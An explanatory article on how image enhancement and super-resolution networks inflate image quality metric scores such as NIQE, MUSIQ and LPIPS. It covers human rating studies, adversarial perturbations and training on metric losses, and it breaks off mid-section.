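# How image enhancement models exploit image quality metrics

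## What are image quality metrics, and what does it mean to exploit one?

An image quality metric is a program that scores an image, and the score is meant to predict how people would rate the image's quality. Researchers use these metrics to compare image enhancement networks, which remove noise, reduce blur or turn a small picture into a larger, more detailed one (super-resolution). However, a network's output can score higher without looking any better to people.

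Image quality metrics and human raters can rank images differently, as *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) shows. *PULSE* enlarged 16-by-16-pixel thumbnails of faces by searching the outputs of a face-generating network for 1024-by-1024 faces that shrink back to the same thumbnails. On NIQE, a metric on which lower is better, the generated faces averaged 2.47 and the original photographs 3.90, so the generated faces scored better than the real ones. In a separate test on smaller, 128-by-128 images, 40 human raters scored the originals higher, giving them an average of 3.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.60 for PULSE's faces.

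Nobody had trained PULSE on NIQE, so this was not cheating. The thumbnail has 256 pixels and the output has about a million, so nearly all the detail in the face is invented. NIQE takes only the finished image as input and cannot penalize invented detail, so a restored face can score better than the original even if it looks like a different person. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) recounts that users soon found the system did badly on people with non-Caucasian features. Menon and colleagues suspected that the cause was the face generator, which produces white faces much more often than others.

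### Human ratings and why metrics replaced them

The standard measure of how good an image looks to people is the mean opinion score, the average of several viewers' ratings. For *DISRQAD*, Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) collected these scores for 14,000 super-resolution outputs. Viewers rated each output on a five-category scale from "very poor" to "excellent", without seeing the small input or the original. Each output got at least 13 ratings. In a pilot, 13 ratings ranked the images in almost the same order as 20 did.

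That took more than 200,000 judgments from over 80 people. Ten years earlier, in *Learning a No-Reference Quality Metric for Single-Image Super-Resolution*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2016) collected 81,000 scores from 50 people for 1,620 images. They averaged the middle 40 scores for each image to exclude outliers. Asking which image looks better in every possible pair would have required about 1.3 million comparisons.

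A metric scores an image in seconds and gives the same answer every time. Even Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*, grant that metrics make comparisons reproducible and easy to scale. Of the restoration methods they surveyed, 96% were evaluated with PSNR and 19% with a user study. Unlike a panel of viewers, many metrics are also differentiable, which means a computer can work out how to change each pixel to raise the score. This makes them usable in training but also easy to exploit.

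### How a super-resolution network learns

A super-resolution network usually learns from pairs of small and large images. Researchers take a sharp photograph, the ground truth, and make the small version themselves. Li, Pei and Zeng (2021), in *From Beginner to Master*, write the most common recipe as

$$I_{\text{small}} = (I \otimes \kappa)\downarrow_s + n$$

where $I$ is the photograph, $\kappa$ a blur, $\downarrow_s$ a reduction in size by the factor $s$, and $n$ added noise. The network $F$, with weights $\theta$, enlarges the small image again. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the result lies from the photograph, and training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the loss down:

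$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(I_{\text{small}}),\, I\big)$$

The simplest losses compare two images pixel by pixel. Mean squared error (MSE), for example, averages the squared differences between their pixel values. Developers often add a term that compares the features a separate neural network extracts from each image, or an adversarial term based on a network trained to distinguish the model's outputs from real photographs.

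### Full-reference metrics

A full-reference metric compares the output with the original. That works in a laboratory, where the small image came from a large one. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. For ordinary images with pixel values from 0 to 255,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels (dB). An MSE of 100 gives 28.1 dB, and cutting it to 25 gives 34.2 dB. SSIM (structural similarity) goes through both images window by window and compares brightness, contrast and structure, meaning whether light and dark rise and fall in the same places.

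Both miss things that people notice at once. Blur, for example, changes the look of a picture a lot and its squared error only a little, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out. Their alternative, LPIPS, feeds both images into a network that somebody has already trained to recognise objects, and compares the activations inside it:

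$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{F}^l_{hw} - \hat{F}^l_{0hw}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{F}^l_{hw}$ is the normalised list of activations at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$ for one image, and $\hat{F}^l_{0hw}$ is the same for the other. The formula subtracts them, weights each channel by $w_l$, squares the results, averages over the $H_l W_l$ positions and adds up the layers. The weights come from 484,000 human judgments, in which someone looked at a small patch and two distorted versions of it and picked the version closer to the original.

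*Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces DISTS, a metric that compares both the average of each feature map (texture) and its point-by-point correlation (structure). Swapping one patch of grass for another therefore changes the score only slightly.

### No-reference metrics

An old photograph or a phone snapshot has no better version to compare with. A no-reference metric therefore works from the output alone.

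The older ones rely on a regularity of photographs. Take each pixel, subtract the average brightness around it and divide by the local contrast. In an undistorted photograph the resulting values follow a curve of a characteristic shape, and blur, noise or compression changes that shape. NIQE describes the curves as a list of numbers for each patch of the image and fits a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to those lists. Its makers fitted another Gaussian in advance to good photographs. The score is the distance between the two:

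$$\text{NIQE} = \sqrt{(\nu_1-\nu_2)^\top \left(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1} (\nu_1-\nu_2)}$$

with $\nu$ for the means and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrices. No human ratings go into it, and avoiding the need for them was the reason for developing it, according to *Deep learning techniques for blind image super-resolution* (2023). BRISQUE starts from similar statistics but turns them into a score with a regression fitted to human ratings.

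MUSIQ and MANIQA also learn from ratings, but they are transformers, neural networks that split an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. MUSIQ processes the image at several sizes. MANIQA splits a crop into 8-by-8-pixel patches, predicts a score and a weight for each, and returns the weighted average. Both are small by current standards. Yu and colleagues list 27 million parameters for MUSIQ and 135 million for MANIQA, whose largest rating dataset has 23,000 images. The restoration networks being tested can have billions of parameters and be trained on 20 million images.

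CLIP-IQA uses CLIP, a network that learned from some 400 million captioned pictures to match images with text. It measures how similar the image is to the prompt "Good photo." ($s_1$) and to "Bad photo." ($s_2$), and converts the two into a share:

$$q = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

The table gives each metric's range and whether a higher or lower score is better. The last two columns use figures from *OmniVR* (2026), which describes a system for restoring archival film. *OmniVR* degraded 71 clean clips, restored them and scored both versions. For the full-reference metrics, the clean column shows the score any original gets when compared with itself.

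| Metric | Range | Better | Clean original | Restored by OmniVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0 dB upwards, no limit | higher | infinite | – |
| SSIM | −1 to 1, in practice 0 to 1 | higher | 1 | – |
| LPIPS | 0 upwards, rarely above 1 | lower | 0 | – |
| DISTS | 0 to about 1 | lower | 0 | – |
| NIQE | 0 upwards, no limit | lower | 4.03 | 4.11 |
| BRISQUE | roughly 0 to 100 | lower | 25.48 | 24.75 |
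| MUSIQ | roughly 0 to 100 | higher | 67.49 | 71.17 |
| MANIQA | roughly 0 to 1 | higher | 0.477 | 0.487 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0 to 1 | higher | 0.558 | 0.543 |

An output can score better than the original on a no-reference metric, but not on a full-reference one. In the OmniVR paper, the restored clips score better than the clean originals on MUSIQ, MANIQA and BRISQUE, and slightly worse on NIQE and CLIP-IQA. The paper cautions that a better score than the clean original's does not mean greater fidelity to the source.

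An enhanced image may deserve a higher score than its original, because the originals in test sets are often mediocre photographs. *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* (Zhang, Rangrej et al., 2025) uses a dataset in which people compared originals with four enhanced versions. Only 1,270 of its 20,193 sets contained a version that people thought worse than the original. Checking whether a higher score is deserved requires human ratings of the same images.

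### How well metrics agree with people

Researchers check a metric by comparing its ordering of images with the ordering from human ratings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of image $i$, and there are $n$ images without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orderings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If a metric ranks five images as people do but swaps the last two, the correlation is 0.9.

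Real correlations are lower, and they depend on which kind of network made the images. Kukuzei and colleagues tested 51 metric configurations. The median correlation with mean opinion scores was 0.65 on outputs of older kinds of network and 0.27 on outputs of diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step and invent a lot of detail as they do. MUSIQ's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.27, and NIQE's fell from 0.36 to slightly below zero.

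*Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation* (Su, Rocafort and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results for the classic metrics. On DIV2K, a widely used test set, SSIM had a correlation of −0.35 with viewers' preferences and PSNR −0.08, against 0.59 for CLIP-IQA. In the larger study by Kukuzei and colleagues, PSNR's correlation on diffusion outputs was weak but still positive, at 0.26. The difference is probably due partly to what each team compared. Su and colleagues computed the correlation among rival versions of the same picture, then averaged across scenes. Kukuzei and colleagues pooled different scenes and kinds of damage, so a metric could achieve a higher correlation by separating badly damaged inputs from mildly damaged ones. Choosing between two networks is more like comparing versions of the same picture.

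Both studies also measured agreement on images from existing networks, most of which were not tuned to the metric being tested. The figures may not hold for networks that are optimised for it.

### The tradeoff between fidelity and realism

PSNR performs poorly for a mathematical reason. Suppose a pixel in the original was equally likely to be black (0) or white (255), and the small image contains no information about which it was. A network that always outputs mid-grey has a mean squared error of about 16,256. A network that picks black or white at random produces realistic pixels and is exactly right half the time, but its error is twice as large, so its PSNR is 3 dB lower. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018), Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved a general version of this result: beyond a certain point, no method can make its outputs statistically more like real photographs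 without raising its average error against the originals. A fall in PSNR is therefore not by itself evidence of exploitation, because a genuine gain in realism can also cause it.

### Score inflation and its three routes

Score inflation is an improvement in a metric's score without a matching improvement in the quality people see. Exploiting a metric means producing score inflation, intentionally or not. Score inflation undermines the common inference that images with better scores look better. For example, *Advancements in Image Resolution* (2024) treats lower BRISQUE values on enlarged satellite images as confirmation that the images look better.

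**A deliberate attack on one image.** The attacker leaves the metric $Q$ alone and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that raises the score as far as possible:

$$\max_{\delta} \; Q(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

The result is an adversarial perturbation, and $\varepsilon$ is its perturbation budget. In a white-box attack the attacker can compute the metric's gradients, while in a black-box attack they can only try changes and observe the score. Yu and colleagues raised no-reference scores with a cruder method, unsharp masking, which is an ordinary sharpening filter.

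**A network trained on the metric.** Here the metric enters the training objective as a metric loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(I_{\text{small}}), I\big) - \lambda\, Q\big(F_\theta(I_{\text{small}})\big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives the score more weight. Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues did this with MUSIQ, and plain tuning left structured noise, which they compare to an adversarial attack, in the images. Restricting the training to a small set of added weights removed the noise. One of the restricted networks averaged 72.69 on MUSIQ, higher than the 69.64 obtained by taking the best-scoring reference for every test image. Some of the improvement looks real, since people in a user study preferred their full method to the baseline, but the study does not show how much of the higher score comes from real improvement.

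A metric can also affect training without being part of the loss, for example as the reward in reinforcement learning. *QualiTeacher* (2026) instead uses metrics to score the images that a network learns to imitate. A few outputs had grid-like patterns, which disappeared when the developers replaced MUSIQ with another metric.

A team can exploit a metric by training several versions of a network and keeping the one with the best score, even if it never uses the metric's gradients and doesn't mean to cheat. If ten versions are equally good and the metric's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, the top score will on average be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of that error.

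Systematic errors do more damage. *SRSR* (2025), which presents a text-guided super-resolution system, reports that removing one component improved NIQE, MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA but reduced fidelity and visual quality. Anyone choosing by those four metrics would have kept the worse version. *ScaleResfusion* (2026) describes a rival system that has higher MUSIQ and MANIQA scores but visibly stronger artefacts. Both teams had a motive to find fault with metrics on which their own systems do poorly. The SRSR result is harder to dismiss because it compares two versions of one system, and the full-reference metrics also got worse when the component was removed.

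Evidence about one way of exploiting a metric does not necessarily apply to another. An attacker can compute a different change for each image, while a trained network must apply the same weights to every image, and selection can only choose among versions that already exist. So a metric may rank ordinary networks sensibly even if it fails badly under attack, and one that is robust to tiny perturbations may still score over-sharpened images highest.

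## Why can a score rise when the picture does not improve?

Quality metrics have a few weaknesses that let a score rise when the picture does not improve. Many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in score. Metrics fitted to human ratings become unreliable on kinds of image unlike those they were fitted on, and many of them give sharper images higher scores even when the sharpening looks bad. Some metrics score only a short statistical summary of the image, which very different pictures can share.

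### Many tiny changes add up

Treat a metric as a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, a long list of pixel values, and returns a score. Its gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the score rises as each value increases. A small change $\delta$ to the image then moves the score by roughly the sum of the separate effects:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

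With a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon$, each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its gradient entry, and the term then equals $\varepsilon\,|\partial f/\partial x_i|$. Choosing every $\delta_i$ this way gives

$$f\big(x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla f)\big) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla f\|_1$$

where $\|\nabla f\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the gradient entries.

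A 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432 values. Suppose that pixel values and scores both run from 0 to 1, and that every gradient entry is $5\times10^{-5}$ in size. Changing one value by a single brightness level ($\varepsilon = 1/255$) moves the score by only 0.0000002. Changing all of them in the right direction moves it by

$$786{,}432 \times 5\times10^{-5} \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.15$$

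OmniVR's restored clips score 0.01 higher than the clean originals on MANIQA. When every pixel value in an image changes by exactly one level out of 255, the mean squared error between the two versions is 1 and the PSNR is about 48 dB, a difference hardly anyone would see.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because about half the changes push it up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift is $\varepsilon \times 5\times10^{-5} \times \sqrt{786{,}432}$, or about 0.0002, nearly 900 times smaller than when every change pushes the score in the same direction. A metric can therefore look stable when researchers test it with random noise.

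Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument about image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their classifier of handwritten digits misread 89.4% of images perturbed along the gradient. Training on images with random noise reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on gradient-based perturbations reduced it to 17.9%.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, applied the derivation to quality metrics and tested it. They trained four no-reference metrics on rated photographs, then perturbed the test images with one step along the sign of the gradient to raise low scores and lower high ones. The step changed each pixel value by at most 0.005, a little over one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a 0–100 scale, the root-mean-square change in score was 15.5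 points for MANIQA, 19.2 for HyperIQA, 32.8 for DBCNN and 48.1 for LinearityIQA. The change of about 15 points in the worked example is close to the smallest of these. HyperIQA's rankings of the images before and after the attack were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.04).

The formula is accurate only for small steps, because it treats the gradient as constant while the image changes. Stronger attacks therefore recompute the gradient repeatedly. A larger image doesn't necessarily allow a larger gain, because if a metric averages over patches, each pixel counts for less as the number of patches grows.

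Training a network on a metric loss uses the same gradient. If $x = F_\theta(s)$ is the network's output for a small image $s$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta f = \left(\frac{\partial F_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla f$$

Each training step adjusts the weights to shift the outputs along $\nabla f$, the gradient of the score, as far as one set of weights allows across many images. The gradient does not indicate which changes people can see, so a faint pattern that raises the score steeply influences training more than a visible repair that raises it slowly.

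### Images unlike the ones a metric learned from

Yu and colleagues note that the classic rating datasets used to train metrics such as MUSIQ and MANIQA are years old and contain mostly synthetic distortions, at limited resolution and with fairly simple content. Current restoration networks produce different errors. The table shows how much metrics and restoration networks differ in size, using figures from the same paper. SUPIR and HYPIR are restoration networks built on image generators, and DeQA-Score is a newer metric built on a language model.

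| Model | Job | Training images | Training resolution | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ | scoring | four rating datasets, 10,000 to 250,000 each | original size, 384 and 224 pixels | 27 million |
| MANIQA | scoring | five rating datasets, 900 to 23,000 each | 224 × 224 crops | 135 million |
| DeQA-Score | scoring | four rating datasets, 10,000 to 23,000 each | 448 × 448 | 7 billion |
| SUPIR | restoring | 20 million | 512 × 512 | over 3 billion |
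| HYPIR | restoring | 20 million | 1024 × 1024 | 12 billion |

Yu and colleagues suggest that this gap in scale may be one reason metrics work poorly on generated detail, but they don't test the idea.

*How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran 354 damaged images through 20 restoration and generation models and had 56 people rate the 7,080 results. Besides overall quality, the raters scored detail from −3 (far too little) to +3 (far too much). Older networks, trained for low pixel error or with an adversarial loss, never produced too much detail. Diffusion models sometimes did, adding coarse wrinkles to skin or cluttering a street with extra lines. A metric fitted to older images has had few examples from which to learn that excess detail looks bad.

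The metrics did poorly on these images. The rank correlation with overall ratings was 0.16 for NIQE, 0.36 for MANIQA, 0.38 for MUSIQ and 0.39 for CLIP-IQA. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues trained MANIQA on 80% of a set of photographs and tested it on the other 20%, the correlation was 0.88.

The kind of training image seems to matter more than the size of the metric. DeQA-Score, which has 7 billion parameters, reached a correlation of only 0.41, barely higher than CLIP-IQA, which has 38 million. Yin and colleagues then used the DeQA-Score method to train a metric on 90% of their own ratings, and it reached a correlation of 0.66 on the remaining 10%. Those remaining ratings probably cover outputs of the same 20 models, so the retrained metric may do worse on outputs of future models.

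Optimisation makes this problem worse because it looks for the images on which a metric is wrong. Write the score as true quality plus an error:

$$f(x) = q(x) + e(x)$$

Fitting a metric to ratings keeps its error $e$ small on images like the rated ones but does not limit it on other images. A network trained to raise the score $f$ may well start by raising the quality $q$, for example by removing obvious blur. Once those gains run out, it can raise $f$ further only by producing images with a large positive error, and these are most likely to be unlike anything in the rating data.

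### Higher scores for sharper images

One of these errors is that many learned metrics give higher scores to images with more high-frequency content. This is the part of an image that changes quickly from pixel to pixel, such as edges, fine texture and noise.

The simplest way to add high-frequency content is unsharp masking. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of how phone cameras process images, gives the formula

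$$u_{\text{sharp}} = u + \kappa\,(u - G_\sigma u)$$

where $G_\sigma u$ is a blurred copy of the image $u$. Subtracting the blurred copy leaves only the fine detail, and the filter adds that detail back with strength $\kappa$. Take an edge where brightness jumps from 100 to 150, and suppose that blurring turns the pixels on either side into 110 and 140. With $\kappa = 1$, the dark side becomes 90 and the bright side 160. The edge has more contrast than before, and with a strong setting it gets a visible halo. The filter computes everything from the image it was given, so it recovers no information about the scene.

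Yu and colleagues used this filter to raise scores on metrics such as MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA. Changing whether software applied anti-aliasing when shrinking an image could also raise the scores noticeably. Anti-aliasing is a slight blur, normally applied before shrinking, that keeps detail too fine for the smaller grid from turning into jagged edges and false patterns. The demonstrations use example images, so they establish that such tricks can work but not how often or by how much on average.

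Sharpening can be a real improvement. Sharpness is one of the main things people look for in a photograph, and a slightly soft picture may deserve a higher score after mild unsharp masking. But scores also stay high when the sharpening has gone too far, which is evidence of a flaw in the metrics. Yu and colleagues show results with over-sharpening or too much invented texture that look unnatural and still get very high scores on all three metrics. *ScaleResfusion* describes the same bias towards sharpness, and also one towards contrast and rich texture.

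Deliberate blur causes the opposite error. A portrait photographer may blur the background, and a moving car leaves a streak. A metric that cannot identify what is in the picture scores both as damage. Yu and colleagues give examples in which metrics give higher scores to images with more high-frequency content everywhere, and some processed images score above the ground truth. Tuning a restoration network to such a metric rewards it for sharpening backgrounds that should stay soft.

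The bias probably comes from the rating data. The common fault in older images was too little detail, so the rule "more detail is better" nearly always fitted the ratings. It still works as a rough guide. On one benchmark, average scores on the three metrics are lowest for networks trained for low pixel error, higher for adversarial networks and highest for diffusion models, and people's preferences mostly follow the same order. The rule fails when a network can produce too much detail.

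Comparing the output with an original can prevent this error. *Sharpening the Ensemble* (2026) describes a system that fills in missing regions of brain scans. Its developers tried unsharp masking as an alternative to their refinement step, but no setting improved SSIM. With the blur width fixed, increasing the strength from 0.5 to 2 lowered SSIM from 0.877 to 0.859 and raised the mean squared error from 0.0043 to 0.0071. The filter amplified detail that did not match the patient's anatomy.

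### Different pictures with the same statistics

NIQE uses no human ratings, but a model can still exploit it because it reduces each image to 702 numbers. It describes each patch with 36 numbers and fits a Gaussian to these descriptions. The Gaussian has 36 means and 666 distinct variances and covariances. A 512-by-512 color image has 786,432 values, so an enormous number of different images must have nearly the same score.

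The Gaussian that NIQE fits to the features of an image's patches does not record where each patch was. Shuffling those patches would scramble the scene but barely change the score, because only pixels near the cuts would have new neighbours. NIQE in its usual form also uses only brightness, so it does not detect a colour error that leaves brightness unchanged.

No-reference metrics that use a much richer description of the image than NIQE does still cannot penalize invented content, just as NIQE could not penalize it in PULSE's faces. *HarnessIR* (2026), which presents a restoration system built on large image-and-text models, shows restored pictures that score much higher than their originals on no-reference metrics, even though the network has largely repainted the objects and lettering. According to the paper, such cases were rare with earlier networks but can be common with diffusion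 models.

Comparing an image with the original does not help if the metric first reduces both to the same few statistics. Ding, Ma and colleagues showed this in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (2020). They started from random noise or a heavily compressed copy of a photograph, and adjusted the pixels to get the best possible score against the original photograph on each of 17 full-reference metrics. The score improved substantially every time. Optimizing for a few of the metrics, including DISTS and MS-SSIM (a multi-scale version of SSIM), recovered the original. With many of the others, the final image looked worse than the starting one.

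GMSD, one of the metrics in that study, has a flaw that is visible in its formula. It compares the strength of edges at each of $N$ pixels, which gives a similarity $s_i$, and then takes the standard deviation:

$$\text{GMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}$$

A lower score is better and 0 is perfect, but the score is also 0 if every part of the image is equally badly distorted, because all the $s_i$ are then the same. MAD, which compares statistics of local patterns, can also give a good score to a distorted image. Networks trained on it covered their outputs with white dots, which barely changed those statistics, so the score stayed good.

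A metric can discard some information without harm, as DISTS does when it tolerates swapped patches of grass, but discarding something that viewers notice causes problems.

### Why a high correlation with viewers is not enough

A metric's correlation with viewers depends partly on how much the test images differ in quality. If the errors are independent of quality, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between score and quality is

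$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of true quality and $\sigma_e$ the spread of the errors. Suppose the errors have a spread of 5 points. On a test set that runs from ruined to perfect images, with a quality spread of 20, the correlation is 0.97. Among the outputs of several good networks, where quality varies by only 3 points, the same metric manages 0.51. Su and colleagues make the same point about super-resolution: many metrics were designed to detect large, obvious damage and fail on the subtle differences between modern outputs.

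Optimising a network against a metric breaks the assumption that the metric's errors are independent of how the images were made. A metric's good results on a fixed test set don't carry over to the images a network finds by raising the score, because the test set contains only the distortions its makers thought of.

Ding and colleagues measured how large the difference can be. For each of four tasks, they trained a separate network on each of 11 full-reference metrics, making 44 networks. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric got the best average score on that metric. Then 25 people compared pairs of outputs shown next to the original. The table lists each metric's rank correlation on TID2013, a standard set of 3,000 artificially distorted images, and the share of viewers' choices that the metric matched on the optimised images. Guessing would match 50%.

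| Metric | Correlation on TID2013 | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.89 | 52% | 47% | 49% | 58% |
| DISTS | 0.83 | 60% | 79% | 70% | 83% |
| GMSD | 0.82 | 42% | 45% | 47% | 57% |
| MS-SSIM | 0.82 | 62% | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | 66% | 79% | 77% | 83% |

VSI, which compares edges, colour and the parts of a picture that attract attention, has the highest correlation on the standard set but does about as well as guessing on the optimised images. LPIPS is among the best on every task, despite having the lowest correlation in the table. The same team developed DISTS, so its good results call for a little caution, but the viewers did not know the purpose of the study and LPIPS did about as well as DISTS.

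MS-SSIM predicts ratings on the standard datasets far better than mean absolute error, which averages the absolute differences between pixel values. Yet on all four tasks, networks trained on MS-SSIM produced images that were not significantly better than those from networks trained on mean absolute error. Training on several other metrics that correlate strongly with ratings gave worse images than training on mean absolute error. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the artefacts depend on the network and the training method, so another set-up might expose different faults.

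The same problem can affect ordinary products. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, note that some video encoders offer a mode that tunes the compressed video to score higher on VMAF, a learned video-quality metric. The developers meant this mode to improve the picture, but it can lower the quality viewers see.

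## What happens when an enhancement network is trained to raise a no-reference score?

A developer who trains a network on a no-reference metric usually keeps an ordinary loss beside it, to stop the output from drifting away from the original. With mean squared error as the ordinary loss, the objective for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - I_i)^2 \;-\; \lambda\, Q(x), \qquad x = F_\theta(s)$$

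where, as before, $s$ is the small image, $I$ the ground truth and $\lambda$ the weight on the metric $Q$, and $N$ is the number of pixel values. One training step then runs as follows:

1. The network turns $s$ into $x$.
2. The training program compares $x$ with $I$. It also feeds $x$, without $I$, to the metric and gets a score.
3. The program works backwards through the metric's layers, from the score to the pixels, to get the score's gradient.
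4. It combines this with the gradient of the pixel loss, carries the result back through the network's layers, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss.

The metric's weights stay frozen. If they were updated too, training could lower the loss by making the metric give every image the top score.

At pixel value $i$ the combined gradient is

$$g_i = \frac{2(x_i - I_i)}{N} - \lambda \frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i}$$

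and the two parts cancel when

$$x_i - I_i = \frac{\lambda N}{2}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i}$$

So even a network that could reproduce the original exactly would lower its loss by moving away from it. For tiny changes, the squared error grows with the square of the change, while the score grows in proportion to the change, so a small enough change in the direction that raises the score always lowers the loss.

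In the 512-by-512 image from the earlier worked example, every gradient entry has a size of $5\times10^{-5}$. With a weight of only 0.0002, it is worth shifting every pixel value up or down by one brightness level, which raises the score by about 0.15. If the output already had a mean squared error of 100, a pattern of that size unrelated to the existing error would raise it to 101 and lower the PSNR by 0.04 dB. A real network gains less because it uses the same parameters for all images.

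### RankSRGAN: training on an imitation of NIQE

In *RankSRGAN*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to train a super-resolution network on NIQE, but they regarded NIQE as impossible to differentiate because its feature extraction is hand-crafted. They therefore trained a second network, the ranker, to imitate NIQE's ordering of images, and used the ranker as the loss.

To train the ranker, they enlarged photographs with three existing networks: SRResNet, which aims for low pixel error, SRGAN, which adds an adversarial loss, and ESRGAN, a stronger successor to SRGAN. For each pair of versions of the same patch, they recorded which had the better NIQE score. The ranker gives each version a number, and lower is better. If version 1 has the better NIQE score, the ranker's loss for the pair is

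$$\max(0,\; s_1 - s_2 + 0.5)$$

which reaches zero only when version 1's number is lower by at least 0.5. On held-out patches, the ranker's ordering had a rank correlation of 0.88 with NIQE's.

They then trained SRGAN with the objective

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_P + 0.005\,\mathcal{L}_G + 0.03\,\text{sigmoid}\big(R(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_P$ compares the output's features with the original's, $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the adversarial loss and $R$ is the ranker. The sigmoid squeezes the ranker's number into the range from 0 to 1.

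On PIRM-Test, a standard set of 100 images, average NIQE improved from 2.71 for SRGAN to 2.51, while PSNR stayed at about 25.6 dB. There was still a trade-off between the two metrics, since adding a mean squared error loss with a weight of 5 raised PSNR to 26.62 dB but worsened NIQE to 2.72.

In a study with 30 participants, viewers preferred RankSRGAN's images to those of SRGAN and ESRGAN, which is decent evidence of a real gain over SRGAN. The team also reports that the new loss added no artefacts. The adversarial network may have helped prevent them, since a repeated pattern would have made the outputs easy to recognise, but nobody tested this.

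Two years later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published an extended version of *RankSRGAN* that compares the outputs with the originals on held-out photographs. Lower NIQE is better.

| Images | Average NIQE | Share scoring better than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 4.90 | – |
| SRGAN | 4.12 | 76.2% |
| ESRGAN | 3.81 | 86.6% |
| RankSRGAN | 3.74 | 90.4% |

The participants also ranked the originals against the outputs of SRResNet, ESRGAN and RankSRGAN, placing the originals first and RankSRGAN second. This contradicts the NIQE scores for the originals but agrees with them that RankSRGAN beat ESRGAN. Most of the error was present before training on NIQE, because SRGAN already scored 0.78 better than the originals and the ranker added another 0.38. A NIQE score below the original's is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to exploit NIQE, since ordinary adversarial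 training can also produce one.

Once the outputs score better than the originals, further training that makes an output more like its original will tend to worsen its NIQE score. The ranker has the same problem because its labels come from NIQE. In one variant, Zhang, Liu and colleagues replaced ESRGAN's outputs with the originals in the ranker's training set. The resulting network had a slightly worse NIQE score (2.58) but a PSNR about 0.4 dB higher. They concede that a better score on a metric like NIQE does not always mean better visual quality.

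The extended version also reports tests of rankers trained on artificially damaged photographs, without any metric. With a ranker trained on blurred copies, the enhancement network produced sharp edges and smooth transitions but poorer complex detail. With one trained on noisy copies, it hardly improved on SRGAN, because the ranker could not distinguish the outputs of different super-resolution networks. The network's gains depended heavily on which faults the ranker was trained to recognise.

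### Seven metrics used directly as losses

Many newer metrics are neural networks, so an enhancement model can be trained on them directly instead of on an imitation. In *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?*, Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024) did this with seven such metrics and three video super-resolution models: BasicVSR++ (recurrent), iSeeBetter (adversarial) and VRT (a transformer).

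The team first trained each model until it stopped improving on the Charbonnier loss, a smoothed version of absolute pixel error. They then continued training with a metric added to that loss. They tested the models on seven-frame clips, including 100 from Vimeo-90K, 30 from REDS and 35 that they filmed themselves, mostly on phones. They shrank every clip by a factor of four.

They measured the effect on each metric as a relative gain,

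$$\text{gain} = 100\,s\,\frac{M_T - M_B}{M_B}$$

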